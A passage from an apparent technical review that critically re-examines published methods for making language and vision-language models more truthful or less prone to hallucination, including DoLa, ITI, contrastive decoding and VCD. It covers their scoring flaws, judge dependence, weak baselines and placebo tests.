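|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 / 43.4 / 20.8 | 33.5 / 61.8 / 30.6 | 34.2 / 60.4 / 32.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 / 48.8 / 23.9 | 34.3 / 64.9 / 32.8 | 34.7 / 64.1 / 33.3 |

A different prompt could also raise a baseline, but it would be a coincidence for all three metrics to come so close on both models. If both sides got the bonus, the comparison is at least more even, and DoLa's advantage mostly disappears. In Wu and colleagues' results, DoLa lowers MC1 and MC3 on all three models tested and raises MC2 by at most 4 points. Their own method gains 2 to 8 points, but its scoring may also reward length.

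The evidence is less clear for *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026), which chooses the earlier layer by where the model directs its attention instead of by its predictions. The paper follows DoLa's evaluation protocol but doesn't say whether it applied the softmax. For LLaMA-7B, it reports an MC2 of 40.4 for the unmodified model, 56.5 with DoLa and 62.8 with its best variant.

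Sakai and colleagues report that DoLa raises Mistral's MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa scored 48.2 with the softmax and 62.8 without it. The 56.3 matches neither, so we can't tell from it which scoring Sakai and colleagues used. But their four ways of choosing a layer all give Mistral an MC2 of 56.3 or 56.4. If it makes no difference which layer DoLa subtracts, the gain probably doesn't come from facts that emerge at a particular depth.

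Two other numbers in the paper should be read with caution. For LLaMA-33B, DoLa's scores for the true answers to a question have a standard deviation of 31.3. A bonus of about 10 per token would produce that spread if answer lengths varied by three tokens, but the paper doesn't report the unmodified model's standard deviation for comparison. On Gemma-2-2B, DoLa's MC1 is 34.3 but its MC2 is 3.0, which looks like a numerical error.

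Scores for the same model can also be impossible to reconcile across papers. Sakai and colleagues report an MC2 of 44.5 for unmodified Llama-3.2-3B, but *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 74.3. In that paper, DoLa raises MC1 from 18.2 to 54.5 and lowers MC2 to 42.1, while Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised both.

### The reply, and the free-answer results

Chuang and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the critique. The instructions in Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* contain no correction and list only the first LLaMA family as supported. A poster by Chuang and colleagues describes the method as generalizable to new models and tasks but doesn't address the scoring. Their best defence was already in the original appendix, which reports that DoLa clearly beats the baseline with or without the softmax. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this for LLaMA-7B,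 the only model for which the appendix gives both scores.

The scoring fault also doesn't affect DoLa's free-answer results, because softmax never changes which token greedy decoding picks. Chuang and colleagues reported gains in the combined score of 12 to 17 points on the four LLaMA models and 19 points on MPT-7B, which is outside the LLaMA family. Da Silva and colleagues did not test free answers, so their study can't refute these gains.

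On at least one model, LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the combined score only because refusals fell from 38% to 8%. The share of true answers dropped from 62.5% to 56.4%. As with PruneCD, the repetition penalty used with DoLa may have reduced refusals by itself, and Chuang and colleagues don't make clear whether the unmodified model also had one on this test.

*Integrative Decoding* (2024) independently tested DoLa on free-form answers and found almost no effect. DoLa lowered the combined score by 1.6 points on a Llama 2 model and raised it by 1.2 points on another model.

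## A controlled test of fifteen methods on instruction-tuned models

Da Silva and colleagues re-ran DoLa on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether such methods improve the answers a modern chatbot writes. Sun tested this on instruction-tuned models, with free-form answers and stricter controls than most earlier papers. No method that changed the model's activations or token scores clearly beat greedy decoding, while prompts that made the model reason or revise often did. The evidence is fairly good for one learned adapter but thin for DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding.

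### What Sun tested

The fifteen methods include different sampling settings, the three published methods, three learned add-ons, and prompts that ask for reasoning or self-critique. The main add-on is TRACE-LD, a network with 2.3 million parameters that adjusts the model's token scores at each step. The benchmarks are TruthfulQA, the question-answering part of HaluEval, and TriviaQA.

Sun applied six controls. The add-ons learned from HaluEval instead of TruthfulQA, and two judge models graded the answers. Sun also added simple baselines, checked whether answer length or refusals explained a gain, computed confidence intervals, and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds.

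The study lists five models, but most comparisons use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has results only for TRACE-LD and two kinds of prompting. For the models with 1 and 70 billion parameters, Sun reports little beyond self-critique's gains of 6 and 13 points. Sun reports no results for the base version of Llama-3-8B.

With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers that were both true and informative to 59.0% of a set of 100 TruthfulQA questions and 61.1% of all 817. The other methods changed that share as follows.

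| Method | Change on 100 questions | Change on all 817 | p-value (817) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | +2.0 | +1.0 | .489 |
| DoLa, best of seven versions | −1.0 | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding | −2.0 | – | – |
| ITI | −3.0 | – | – |
| TRACE-LD | +1.0 | −2.0 | .225 |
| HiddenSteer (learned) | −6.0 | – | – |
| LoRA (learned) | −10.0 | – | – |
| Self-critique | +12.0 | +3.1 | .021 |

Sun prints −2.0 for ITI, but its score fell from 59 to 56.

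Sun compared three methods with greedy decoding on the full benchmark of 817 questions. Only self-critique had a significant gain, and its p-value of .021 is not corrected for the other two tests. Multiplying it by three, the simplest correction, gives .063, which is not significant at the 5% level.

The result for TRACE-LD is firmer. It corrected 72 wrong answers and turned 88 correct answers wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to +1.1 points, which makes a large gain very unlikely. Sun also trained 43 versions with different settings, and their scores stayed within 4 points of each other. But Sun cites no source for TRACE-LD, so its failure doesn't correct another group's published gain.

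### Did training on test questions inflate the gain?

Sun's main result is that TRACE-LD gained 7.5 points under ordinary conditions and lost 2.0 under strict ones. The 7.5-point gain came from an adapter trained on 27% of TruthfulQA's questions. An adapter trained on HaluEval gained only 1.0 point on 100 questions and lost 2.0 on the full set. The drop from 1.0 to −2.0 is well within the noise, which is about 4.4 points on 100 questions at the rate of changed answers seen here. Sun attributes the drop from 7.5 to 1.0 to contamination, meaning that the first adapter had already seen some of the test questions.

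A second experiment contradicts that explanation. Sun varied the training data and found these changes relative to greedy decoding:

| Training data for the adapter | Share of TruthfulQA seen in training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 512 HaluEval examples | 0% | +1.5 |
| 100 examples similar to the test questions | 0% | +1.0 |
| 40 TruthfulQA questions | 5% | 0 |
| 220 TruthfulQA questions | 27% | −1.5 |

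Contamination is a reasonable worry, but these figures don't show that it inflated the scores. If memorised questions inflated the score, it should rise with the overlap, but here it falls. The same 27% overlap gives +7.5 in one place and −1.5 in the other. Sun doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a different judge, set of test questions or training run. The scores in this experiment are all multiples of half a point, so it probably used 200 questions. Noise would then be about 3 points, which could produce the whole downward trend by chance.

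*TruthFlow* (2025) offers better evidence that training on TruthfulQA can produce misleading gains, although its table presents the result as a success. Its steering method uses a small network to produce a different vector for each question. After training on 408 TruthfulQA questions, the method raised the combined score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the other 409 from 48.0 to 61.2. On HaluEval, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the gains were 0.0, 0.9 and 1.1 points.

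No question appeared in both halves of TruthfulQA, so the network can't have memorised the answers, but it may have learned their style. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), true answers in TruthfulQA typically contain negations or hedges, while false ones are bare positive statements. A model that learns to write "Nothing happens" will do well on questions about superstitions without knowing any more than before. Training on a different benchmark prevents this, whereas removing duplicate questions doesn't, so Sun's control was good even though the experiment meant to justify it failed.

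### The judge can reverse the result

Sun had different judges mark the same answers, with these results:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default instructions | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed marking instructions | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

New instructions for the same judge raised greedy decoding's score by 24 points, although Sun's text says wording has a 7-point effect. An unmodified model's score therefore means little without the judge's exact instructions. The change from +1 to −21 is a more serious problem, because comparing two methods under one judge is supposed to cancel the judge's errors. Qwen-235B must have scored the answers lower because of something TRACE-LD does to them, but Sun doesn't say what.

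Sun also doesn't compare either judge with human ratings, so we can't tell from the table which one is right. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) did make this comparison for its own judges, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge built from Llama 2 7B scored 0.71 on English answers, and the best judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. These judges had been trained for the task, while Sun's were general-purpose models following a prompt.

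Judges' scores differ even more on whether an answer is informative. Three papers tested ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat. *TruthFlow* reports that 89% of answers were informative, with GPT-4 as judge. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports an informativeness of 28% with GPT-5.1, which gave each answer a mark between 0 and 1. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 6% with GPT-5-mini. The prompts and versions of ITI may also differ, but the truth scores were much closer, at 48%, 58% and 55% respectively. The judge's standard for informativeness can therefore largely determine the combined score.

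### Simple baselines, length and refusals

Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 0.3 gained 2 points on the 100 questions, more than TRACE-LD did. Sun concludes that learned methods should have to beat such adjustments, which require no training. The comparison is useful mainly as a measure of noise, since there is little reason to expect slightly random sampling to make a model more truthful than greedy decoding. On all 817 questions, the higher temperature corrected 61 answers and made 53 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight. It changed 114 verdicts in total, about as many as self-critique did (111).

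Sun then checked whether TRACE-LD had only changed the style of the answers. Its 1-point gain fell to 0.5 among answers of similar length and to −2.2 among answers that weren't refusals. All three figures are too small to distinguish from zero on 100 questions, so they can't show that length or refusals affected the result.

Contrastive decoding gives a clearer example of a confound. As Sun raised the weight of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Someone who reported only truth would have seen steady improvement while the model became less useful.

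Repeating the evaluation with other random seeds moved scores by about 1.3 points. Sun estimates the smallest detectable effect at 4.8 points, but gives this figure for 817 questions in one place and for 200 in another. The figure is about right for 817 questions. For 200 questions, the smallest detectable effect would be nearly 10 points at the same rate of changed answers.

### A weak test of the published methods

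As the abstract states, no token-level method achieved a significant improvement on the full benchmark, but Sun reports no full-benchmark results for DoLa, ITI or contrastive decoding. ITI lost 3 points on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12 to +6, assuming that it changed answers as often as TRACE-LD did. That interval includes most of the gains that competitors measured for ITI on newer models.

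The main table also puts contrastive decoding at a disadvantage by showing it with a weight of 0.5, where it scores 57. With a weight of 0.1, it reached 66%, higher than greedy decoding's 59 or 61. Sun shows DoLa and ITI at what the table calls their best settings, though DoLa's "best of seven" scores 58 and Sun elsewhere gives the seven versions a range of 58 to 60. Contrastive decoding's 7-point gain on 100 questions could easily be luck, especially since Sun tried several weights, but the method needed a full test more than the adapter did.

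ITI may have been applied too weakly in this test. Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5 and reports that 1 worked best. Li and colleagues, who measured strength in standard deviations, found that 15 to 20 worked best. If Sun used the same unit, the strongest setting was at most a third of that. But Sun gives no formula, and some steering methods instead multiply the raw difference between the average activations for true and false answers. On that scale, a strength of 1 already changes the activations substantially.

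Zhan and colleagues ran ITI at a range of strengths on Llama 2 7B Chat, whose MC1 score was 28.5 without steering. It scored 30.5 at a strength of 1, 34.5 at 5, 35.2 at 10 and 26.1 at 20. If Sun measured strength in the same unit, the setting in the main table would have given less than a third of the possible gain on that model, but a strength of 5, which Sun also tried without success, would have given nearly all of it. Too little strength could therefore explain the poor result, but it is not an obvious explanation.

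Sun wrote new versions of DoLa and ITI because, according to the paper, the official code doesn't support Llama 3. This is wrong for ITI, since Justin Ji replicated the method on Llama 3 models in August 2024 in the official repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*. Running that code would have settled the question of units and removed the risk of errors in a new implementation.

*TruthFlow* supports Sun's conclusion about DoLa and ITI with separate experiments on more questions. On the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, DoLa raised the combined score by 2.9 points and ITI by 1.4. Across six instruction-tuned models, DoLa's effect ranged from −2.0 to +2.9 and ITI's from −5.7 to +3.1. TruthFlow is a competing method, so its experiments may not have used the best settings for DoLa and ITI. ITI also transferred badly. With vectors learned from TruthfulQA, it lowered the combined score from 55.4 to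 46.9 on TriviaQA and from 33.9 to 16.1 on HaluEval. Li and colleagues had found gains on TriviaQA, but in their test the model only had to prefer the right answer to a false one.

### How much did reasoning help?

Sun recommends chain-of-thought prompting as the most robust approach. These are its gains over greedy decoding, along with those of self-critique:

| Model and prompt | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
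|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |

On the same 200 TruthfulQA questions, Llama scored 73.5 with self-critique and 73.0 with chain of thought. The first row shows a gain four times as large for chain of thought as for self-critique, but it uses chain of thought's score on those 200 questions and self-critique's score on all 817, which was 64.1.

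The 200 questions also look unrepresentative. Self-critique gained a net 25 correct answers on them (12.5 points), and again a net 25 on the full benchmark of 817. If the 200 are part of the 817, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. A random 200 would contain about 6 of the net gain on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 25 is more than four standard deviations too high. Either Sun didn't draw the questions at random, or something else changed between the runs, such as the prompt or the judge. In both cases, chain of thought's 12-point gain could shrink just as much on the full benchmark.

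The small loss on Qwen2.5-7B has a similar problem. Its baseline of 76.1% can't come from 200 questions, because each question would be worth half a point. The scores for the other three methods are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that they do come from 200 questions. The −0.6 may therefore be the difference between scores on two different sets of questions.

Sun also tested whether chain of thought scores higher only because it produces longer answers. A version that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences scored 75.0 with an average of 245 characters, less than half of greedy decoding's 554. This rules out longer answers as the explanation, but brevity itself could have raised the score, because a short answer makes fewer claims that could be false. Sun also needed a control that told the model to answer briefly without reasoning first.

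Other variants suggest that the model benefits from a chance to think or revise before its final answer, and that explicit criticism adds nothing. Asking the model to rewrite its answer without criticising it first scored 73.5, the same as critique and revision. Having it answer first and explain afterwards scored 59.5, below the baseline of 61.0.

Chain of thought probably helps somewhat, since it also produced gains on the other benchmarks. But Qwen's jump of about 30 points on HaluEval with either prompt is suspiciously large, given that self-critique added less than a point on TriviaQA. The original answers may have failed because they lacked detail or because of their format. Sun doesn't report truth and informativeness separately for this test, so the figures can't show whether that happened.

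### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

Counting correct answers can miss a small effect, because steering may make a true answer more probable without changing the one the model gives. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) instead measured how steering changed the log-probabilities of prewritten continuations in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, they took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't.

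They compared ITI with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes its steering vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. The figures below are for the quarter of continuations on which the unmodified model was furthest from the desired behaviour. Both columns should be positive.

| Steering towards | Rise for desired continuations | Fall for undesired ones |
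|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Less hallucination (CAA) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Accepting correction (CAA) | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Short-term thinking (CAA) | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| More hallucination (CAA) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

ITI moved both kinds of continuation in the right direction. The CAA vector against hallucination did so more weakly, mainly by making false continuations less likely. The vector for short-term thinking made both kinds less likely, so it did little to steer the model towards the behaviour. Pres and colleagues also give an example of how multiple-choice tests can mislead. With the vector for accepting correction, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" from two options, but it declined the same request when given no options.

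This is modest support for ITI. A quarter of 50 continuations is about a dozen, and the paper gives no error margins. CAA used the same layer and strength for all behaviours, whereas ITI was tested as a ready-made model, likenneth's *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, with an intervention learned from TruthfulQA. Llama 2 7B Chat also preferred nearly all the truthful continuations before steering. ITI therefore mostly strengthened preferences that were already correct, which could explain why it shifts probabilities in this test but corrects few answers in Sun's.

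### Did instruction tuning already capture the gains?

Sun thinks the early gains on base models were real, but that training models to follow instructions and human preferences has since captured much of the same improvement. Fixing the remaining errors may require reasoning, which adjusting token scores can't supply. If Sun is right, the original baselines were fair when the papers appeared but are now out of date.

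Sun's study can't test this idea because it has no results for the base model. Other papers have tested ITI on base models and their instruction-tuned versions under the same conditions. One of them, *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), used the settings that ITI's inventors recommended.

| Tested by | Score | Gain on the base model | Gain on the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
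| Li and colleagues | Combined | LLaMA-7B: +13.0 | Alpaca: +32.6, Vicuna: +22.5 |
| *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* | Combined | LLaMA-7B: +5.4 | Alpaca: +7.3, Vicuna: +11.0 |
| Zhan and colleagues | MC1 | Llama 2 7B: +6.0 | Llama 2 7B Chat: +4.3 |
| Zhan and colleagues | MC1 | Qwen2.5-7B: −8.8 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: −15.7 |

Instruction tuning by itself doesn't remove the gain from ITI. Alpaca and Vicuna gained more than their base model in both studies, and Llama 2 7B Chat gained nearly as much as its base model. The generation of the model seems to matter more, since ITI harms even the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Sun could reply that Alpaca and Vicuna had only light tuning, but that wouldn't explain the harm to a base model. The pattern is similar for DoLa, which Da Silva and colleagues found had no benefit on newer models, such as OLMo 7B, that appear to be base models.

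Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on Qwen because of grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. Llama 3 uses it too. They kept ITI's type of steering vector but chose the heads with their own method and steered each in proportion to its relevance. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.2 to 44.4, whereas ITI had lowered it to 24.5. The result suggests that a modern model could still be improved and that ITI steered the wrong heads. *TruthFlow*'s 13-point gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also suggests some room for improvement, at least on TruthfulQA, although it gained only 2 to 5 points on two Mistral models that started at 70 or above.

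The internal signal also survives instruction tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction separating true from false statements is very similar before and after tuning, and that a direction learned on the base model can steer the tuned one. This is consistent with Sun, because a tuned model can keep the signal and already use it well. But it rules out the simpler explanation that tuning destroys the signal that steering relies on.

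A better prompt can also remove much of the gain, even on the same model. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* reports that ITI raised the combined score of Llama 2 13B Chat by 5.2 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but by only 0.8 when it had 50. This is consistent with the model without examples being a weak baseline.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the training and the prompt independently. They could take a base model and its instruction-tuned version, give each a plain prompt and a carefully tuned one, and measure what steering adds in all four cases. The explanations predict different results in two of them:

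| Model and prompt | Gain if weak baselines explain it | Gain if instruction tuning captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | Large | Large |
| Base, tuned prompt | Small | Large |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Large | Small |
| Instruction-tuned, tuned prompt | Small | Small |

Some results for the second case already exist. On LLaMA-7B with few-shot prompting, ITI's inventors reported that it added 1.9 points, and *Adaptive Activation Steering* reported that it added nothing. Both results support the weak-baseline explanation, but ACT added 7.1 points in the same setting, which supports Sun's explanation. Results for the third case are just as mixed. ITI added 5.2 points on Llama 2 13B Chat and little or nothing on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

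The experiment should use the same judge throughout and tune the steering separately for each model. It would also need more questions than TruthfulQA has, unless the effect is large. The difference between two gains includes the noise in both, so with 817 questions and 160 changed answers per comparison, the smallest detectable difference is about 6 points.

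## Placebo tests of contrastive decoding in models that read images

Comparing a method with a tuned baseline shows whether it is worth using, but not why it works, because the gain could come from a side effect. A placebo control keeps the side effects and removes the mechanism said to produce the gain. If the score stays the same, the mechanism probably didn't produce the gain. Li and colleagues used this kind of control when they tested ITI with a random direction. Researchers have used placebos most extensively to test contrastive decoding in models that read images, where crude substitutes matched or beat the real methods on most scores.

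### Three ways to disturb the model

Multimodal models such as LLaVA-1.5 turn an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. They sometimes describe objects that aren't there, such as an oven in a photo of a kitchen without one. A common explanation is that the language model relies on what such images usually show. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a photo of a black banana. As the noise in the photo increased, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green".

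Their remedy is to contrast the clean image with the noisy one. At the usual strength, α = 1, the contrastive formula becomes 2z − z*, twice the normal score minus the disturbed one. Three methods differ mainly in the disturbance:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, for example that the model is "a confused objects detector".
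- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer.

All three also apply the plausibility constraint, usually with a cutoff of 0.1.

The main test, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object in the image, and the rest name an absent one. The absent objects are chosen at random, from popular objects, or (in the "adversarial" version) from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. For captions, researchers use CHAIR (unrelated to Sun's method of the same name), which compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image. It reports the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of all object mentions that are invented.

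### More "Yes" answers under greedy decoding

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The table shows results on two sets of POPE questions, with images from COCO and GQA. The last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers, because exactly half of the objects asked about are present.

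| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy only | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO, random | SID | 87.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 | 4.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy only | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| GQA, adversarial | SID | 79.9 | 57.8 | 87.7 | 27.9 |

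Both methods push answers towards "Yes". This helps on the COCO questions, where the model answers "No" too often, and hurts on the GQA questions, where it already answers "Yes" too often. Even where VCD raises accuracy, the model answers "Yes" about absent objects almost four times as often as it does without VCD. Accuracy rises only because the model also misses fewer real objects, so POPE accuracy can improve while hallucination gets worse.

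Leng and colleagues expected noise to make the model hallucinate more objects, but with the noisy image it answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. The noise hides the object, so the model tends to answer "No". Contrastive decoding subtracts the noisy-image run, which pushes the final answers towards "Yes".

Yin and colleagues then built two placebos that push answers the same way without any contrast. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. These are the accuracies on COCO images:

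| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy only | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Placebo: prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Placebo: close calls become "Yes" | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

The second placebo beats both real methods on all three sets. Yin and colleagues don't state the threshold for a close call, so they may have tuned it. But tuning the placebo can't explain VCD's results on the other two image collections, GQA and A-OKVQA, where VCD scored below plain greedy decoding in all twelve comparisons on two sizes of LLaVA.

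### Sampling makes a weak baseline

Leng and colleagues had reported much better results, with gains of up to 7.4 points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They drew every answer at random from the model's probabilities, both with and without VCD, but applied the plausibility constraint only with VCD.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the constraint's effect with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top probability, which is 9.12% here. This rules out "Yes", so sampling now always answers "No" too, although the model has not become better at reading the image.

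With two possible answers, a cutoff of 0.1 removes the less likely one only if its probability is below 9.1%. If "Yes" had 20%, it would survive and the model would still be wrong a fifth of the time. The constraint therefore gets only part of the way from sampling to greedy decoding, as these accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B show:

| Questions | Sampling | Sampling with constraint only | Sampling with VCD | Greedy only |
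|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| COCO, popular | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

Yin and colleagues write that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, which is true of the popular and adversarial GQA questions. On the random COCO questions, it accounts for 1.8 of VCD's 4.2 points, and the rest comes with a rise in "Yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%. The last column matters more to a user. It shows that greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation, beats sampling with VCD on four of the six sets and ties on a fifth.

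ICD's figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO and A-OKVQA match those for the constraint alone to the last printed digit, in accuracy, F1 and share of "Yes" answers. Either ICD's contrast had no effect in those runs, or someone copied one row of results into the other.

Some newer papers still leave out the stronger baseline. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) disturbs the image by masking its most prominent objects instead of adding noise. On random POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 scores 84.7 with "regular" decoding, 87.6 with VCD and 89.5 with the paper's method. The paper doesn't include results for greedy decoding or for the constraint alone, and it doesn't report the share of "Yes" answers. Masking the main objects could easily produce the same lean towards "No" in the disturbed run.

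### Captions and the noise placebo

A yes-or-no test might be unfair to methods intended for longer text, so Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object, then the percentage of object mentions that were invented. Lower is better for both.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
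| Sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| VCD | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| SID | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |
| Constraint only | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| Greedy only | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Greedy decoding does best on all three models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the constraint alone lowers the rate of hallucinated captions by nearly 8 points, and adding VCD's contrast raises it again by more than 5. With 500 images, gaps of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence of a real difference, so SID's small lead over the constraint on LLaVA could be chance. Bendre and colleagues extend their conclusion to ICD but report no caption scores for it.

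Their next placebo replaces the contrast with random numbers. They recorded how much VCD and SID changed the scores of the leading tokens, then added noise with the same mean and spread to the normal run's scores, keeping the constraint. On LLaVA, 51.4% of captions contained an invented object with the noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With the noise matched to SID, 51.5% did, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

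The noise contains no information about the image, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the contrast removes invented objects. However, Bendre and colleagues describe drawing new noise at each step but don't make clear whether each token gets its own value. If all tokens shared one value, softmax would cancel it, as it cancels any constant added to every token's score, and only the constraint would remain. The comparison would still count against VCD, but it would repeat the constraint-only test.

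A separate group also found no benefit from VCD in captions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) compared it with greedy decoding on 400 images at three length limits. VCD raised the share of object mentions that were invented at every limit, including from 10.7% to 13.0% at 64 tokens and from 17.9% to 19.5% at 128. Caption length also had a large effect. With greedy decoding, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 28% at 64 tokens to 51% at 128. Length may explain why Yin and colleagues report only 21.6% for greedy decoding on the same model, a share that VCD raised to 25.4% in their test.

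### Does the correction track hallucination?

Matching scores don't prove that a method and its placebo work the same way, because they can change different answers and still get the same average. Bendre and colleagues therefore measured the correction directly. On 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" about 3,700 times, including about 260 times when the object was absent. For each "Yes" answer, they measured how much the contrast raised or lowered the log-odds of "Yes".

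A useful correction pushes false "Yes" answers away from "Yes" more strongly than correct ones. The AUC, also used for hallucination detectors, measures how reliably each method does this. The last two columns compare each method's accuracy with that of a placebo that applies the method's average push to every question.

| Method | AUC | Push on false "Yes" | Push on correct "Yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy with constant push |
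|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9 | 86.4 |

VCD's correction is unrelated to whether the answer is a hallucination, and it pushes 96.5% of the false "Yes" answers further in the wrong direction. The test was sensitive enough to detect a relation, since a correction designed to target absent objects, using a probe on the model's activations, reached an AUC of about 0.89.

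The abstract's claim that the correction is unrelated to hallucination at every layer is too strong for ICD and SID, whose AUCs are clearly above chance. Bendre and colleagues call the relation too weak to be useful because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. But only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations, and such a small group can't explain much variation. If hallucinated and correct "Yes" answers were equally common and the pushes followed a normal distribution, SID's AUC would correspond to about 11% of the variation.

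SID's signal still helps little here because it pushes both groups towards "Yes", so it rarely turns a false "Yes" into a "No". Most of its effect on accuracy must come from "No" answers that become "Yes", which the AUC test excludes. The constant-push test is better evidence because it covers all 9,000 questions. The constant push beats VCD and SID and nearly matches ICD, much as an added constant reproduced DoLa's multiple-choice score. Greedy decoding alone scores 85.5, and the best single constant reaches 86.9.

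SID also shows some of the intended effect in captions. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step on LLaVA, it raised 59% of those naming real objects and lowered 61% of those naming invented ones. But in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, most real and most invented objects moved in the same direction.

### A partial defence, and later methods

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, come closest to a reply. They confirm that the constraint and the shift towards "Yes" distort the usual scores, but argue that some methods do correct errors. Their best example is AvisC, which subtracts the output of a run that keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. On 9,000 POPE questions, AvisC made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "Yes" more often when the object was in the image and less often when it was not. They take this as evidence that AvisC genuinely suppresses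 hallucination.

Their baseline was again sampling. The counts from Bendre and colleagues supply the missing row for greedy decoding, on the same model and benchmark:

| Method | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4 | 8.1 |
| Sampling with VCD | 76.6 | 10.4 |
| Sampling with SID | 78.3 | 8.9 |
| Sampling with AvisC | 76.0 | 7.0 |
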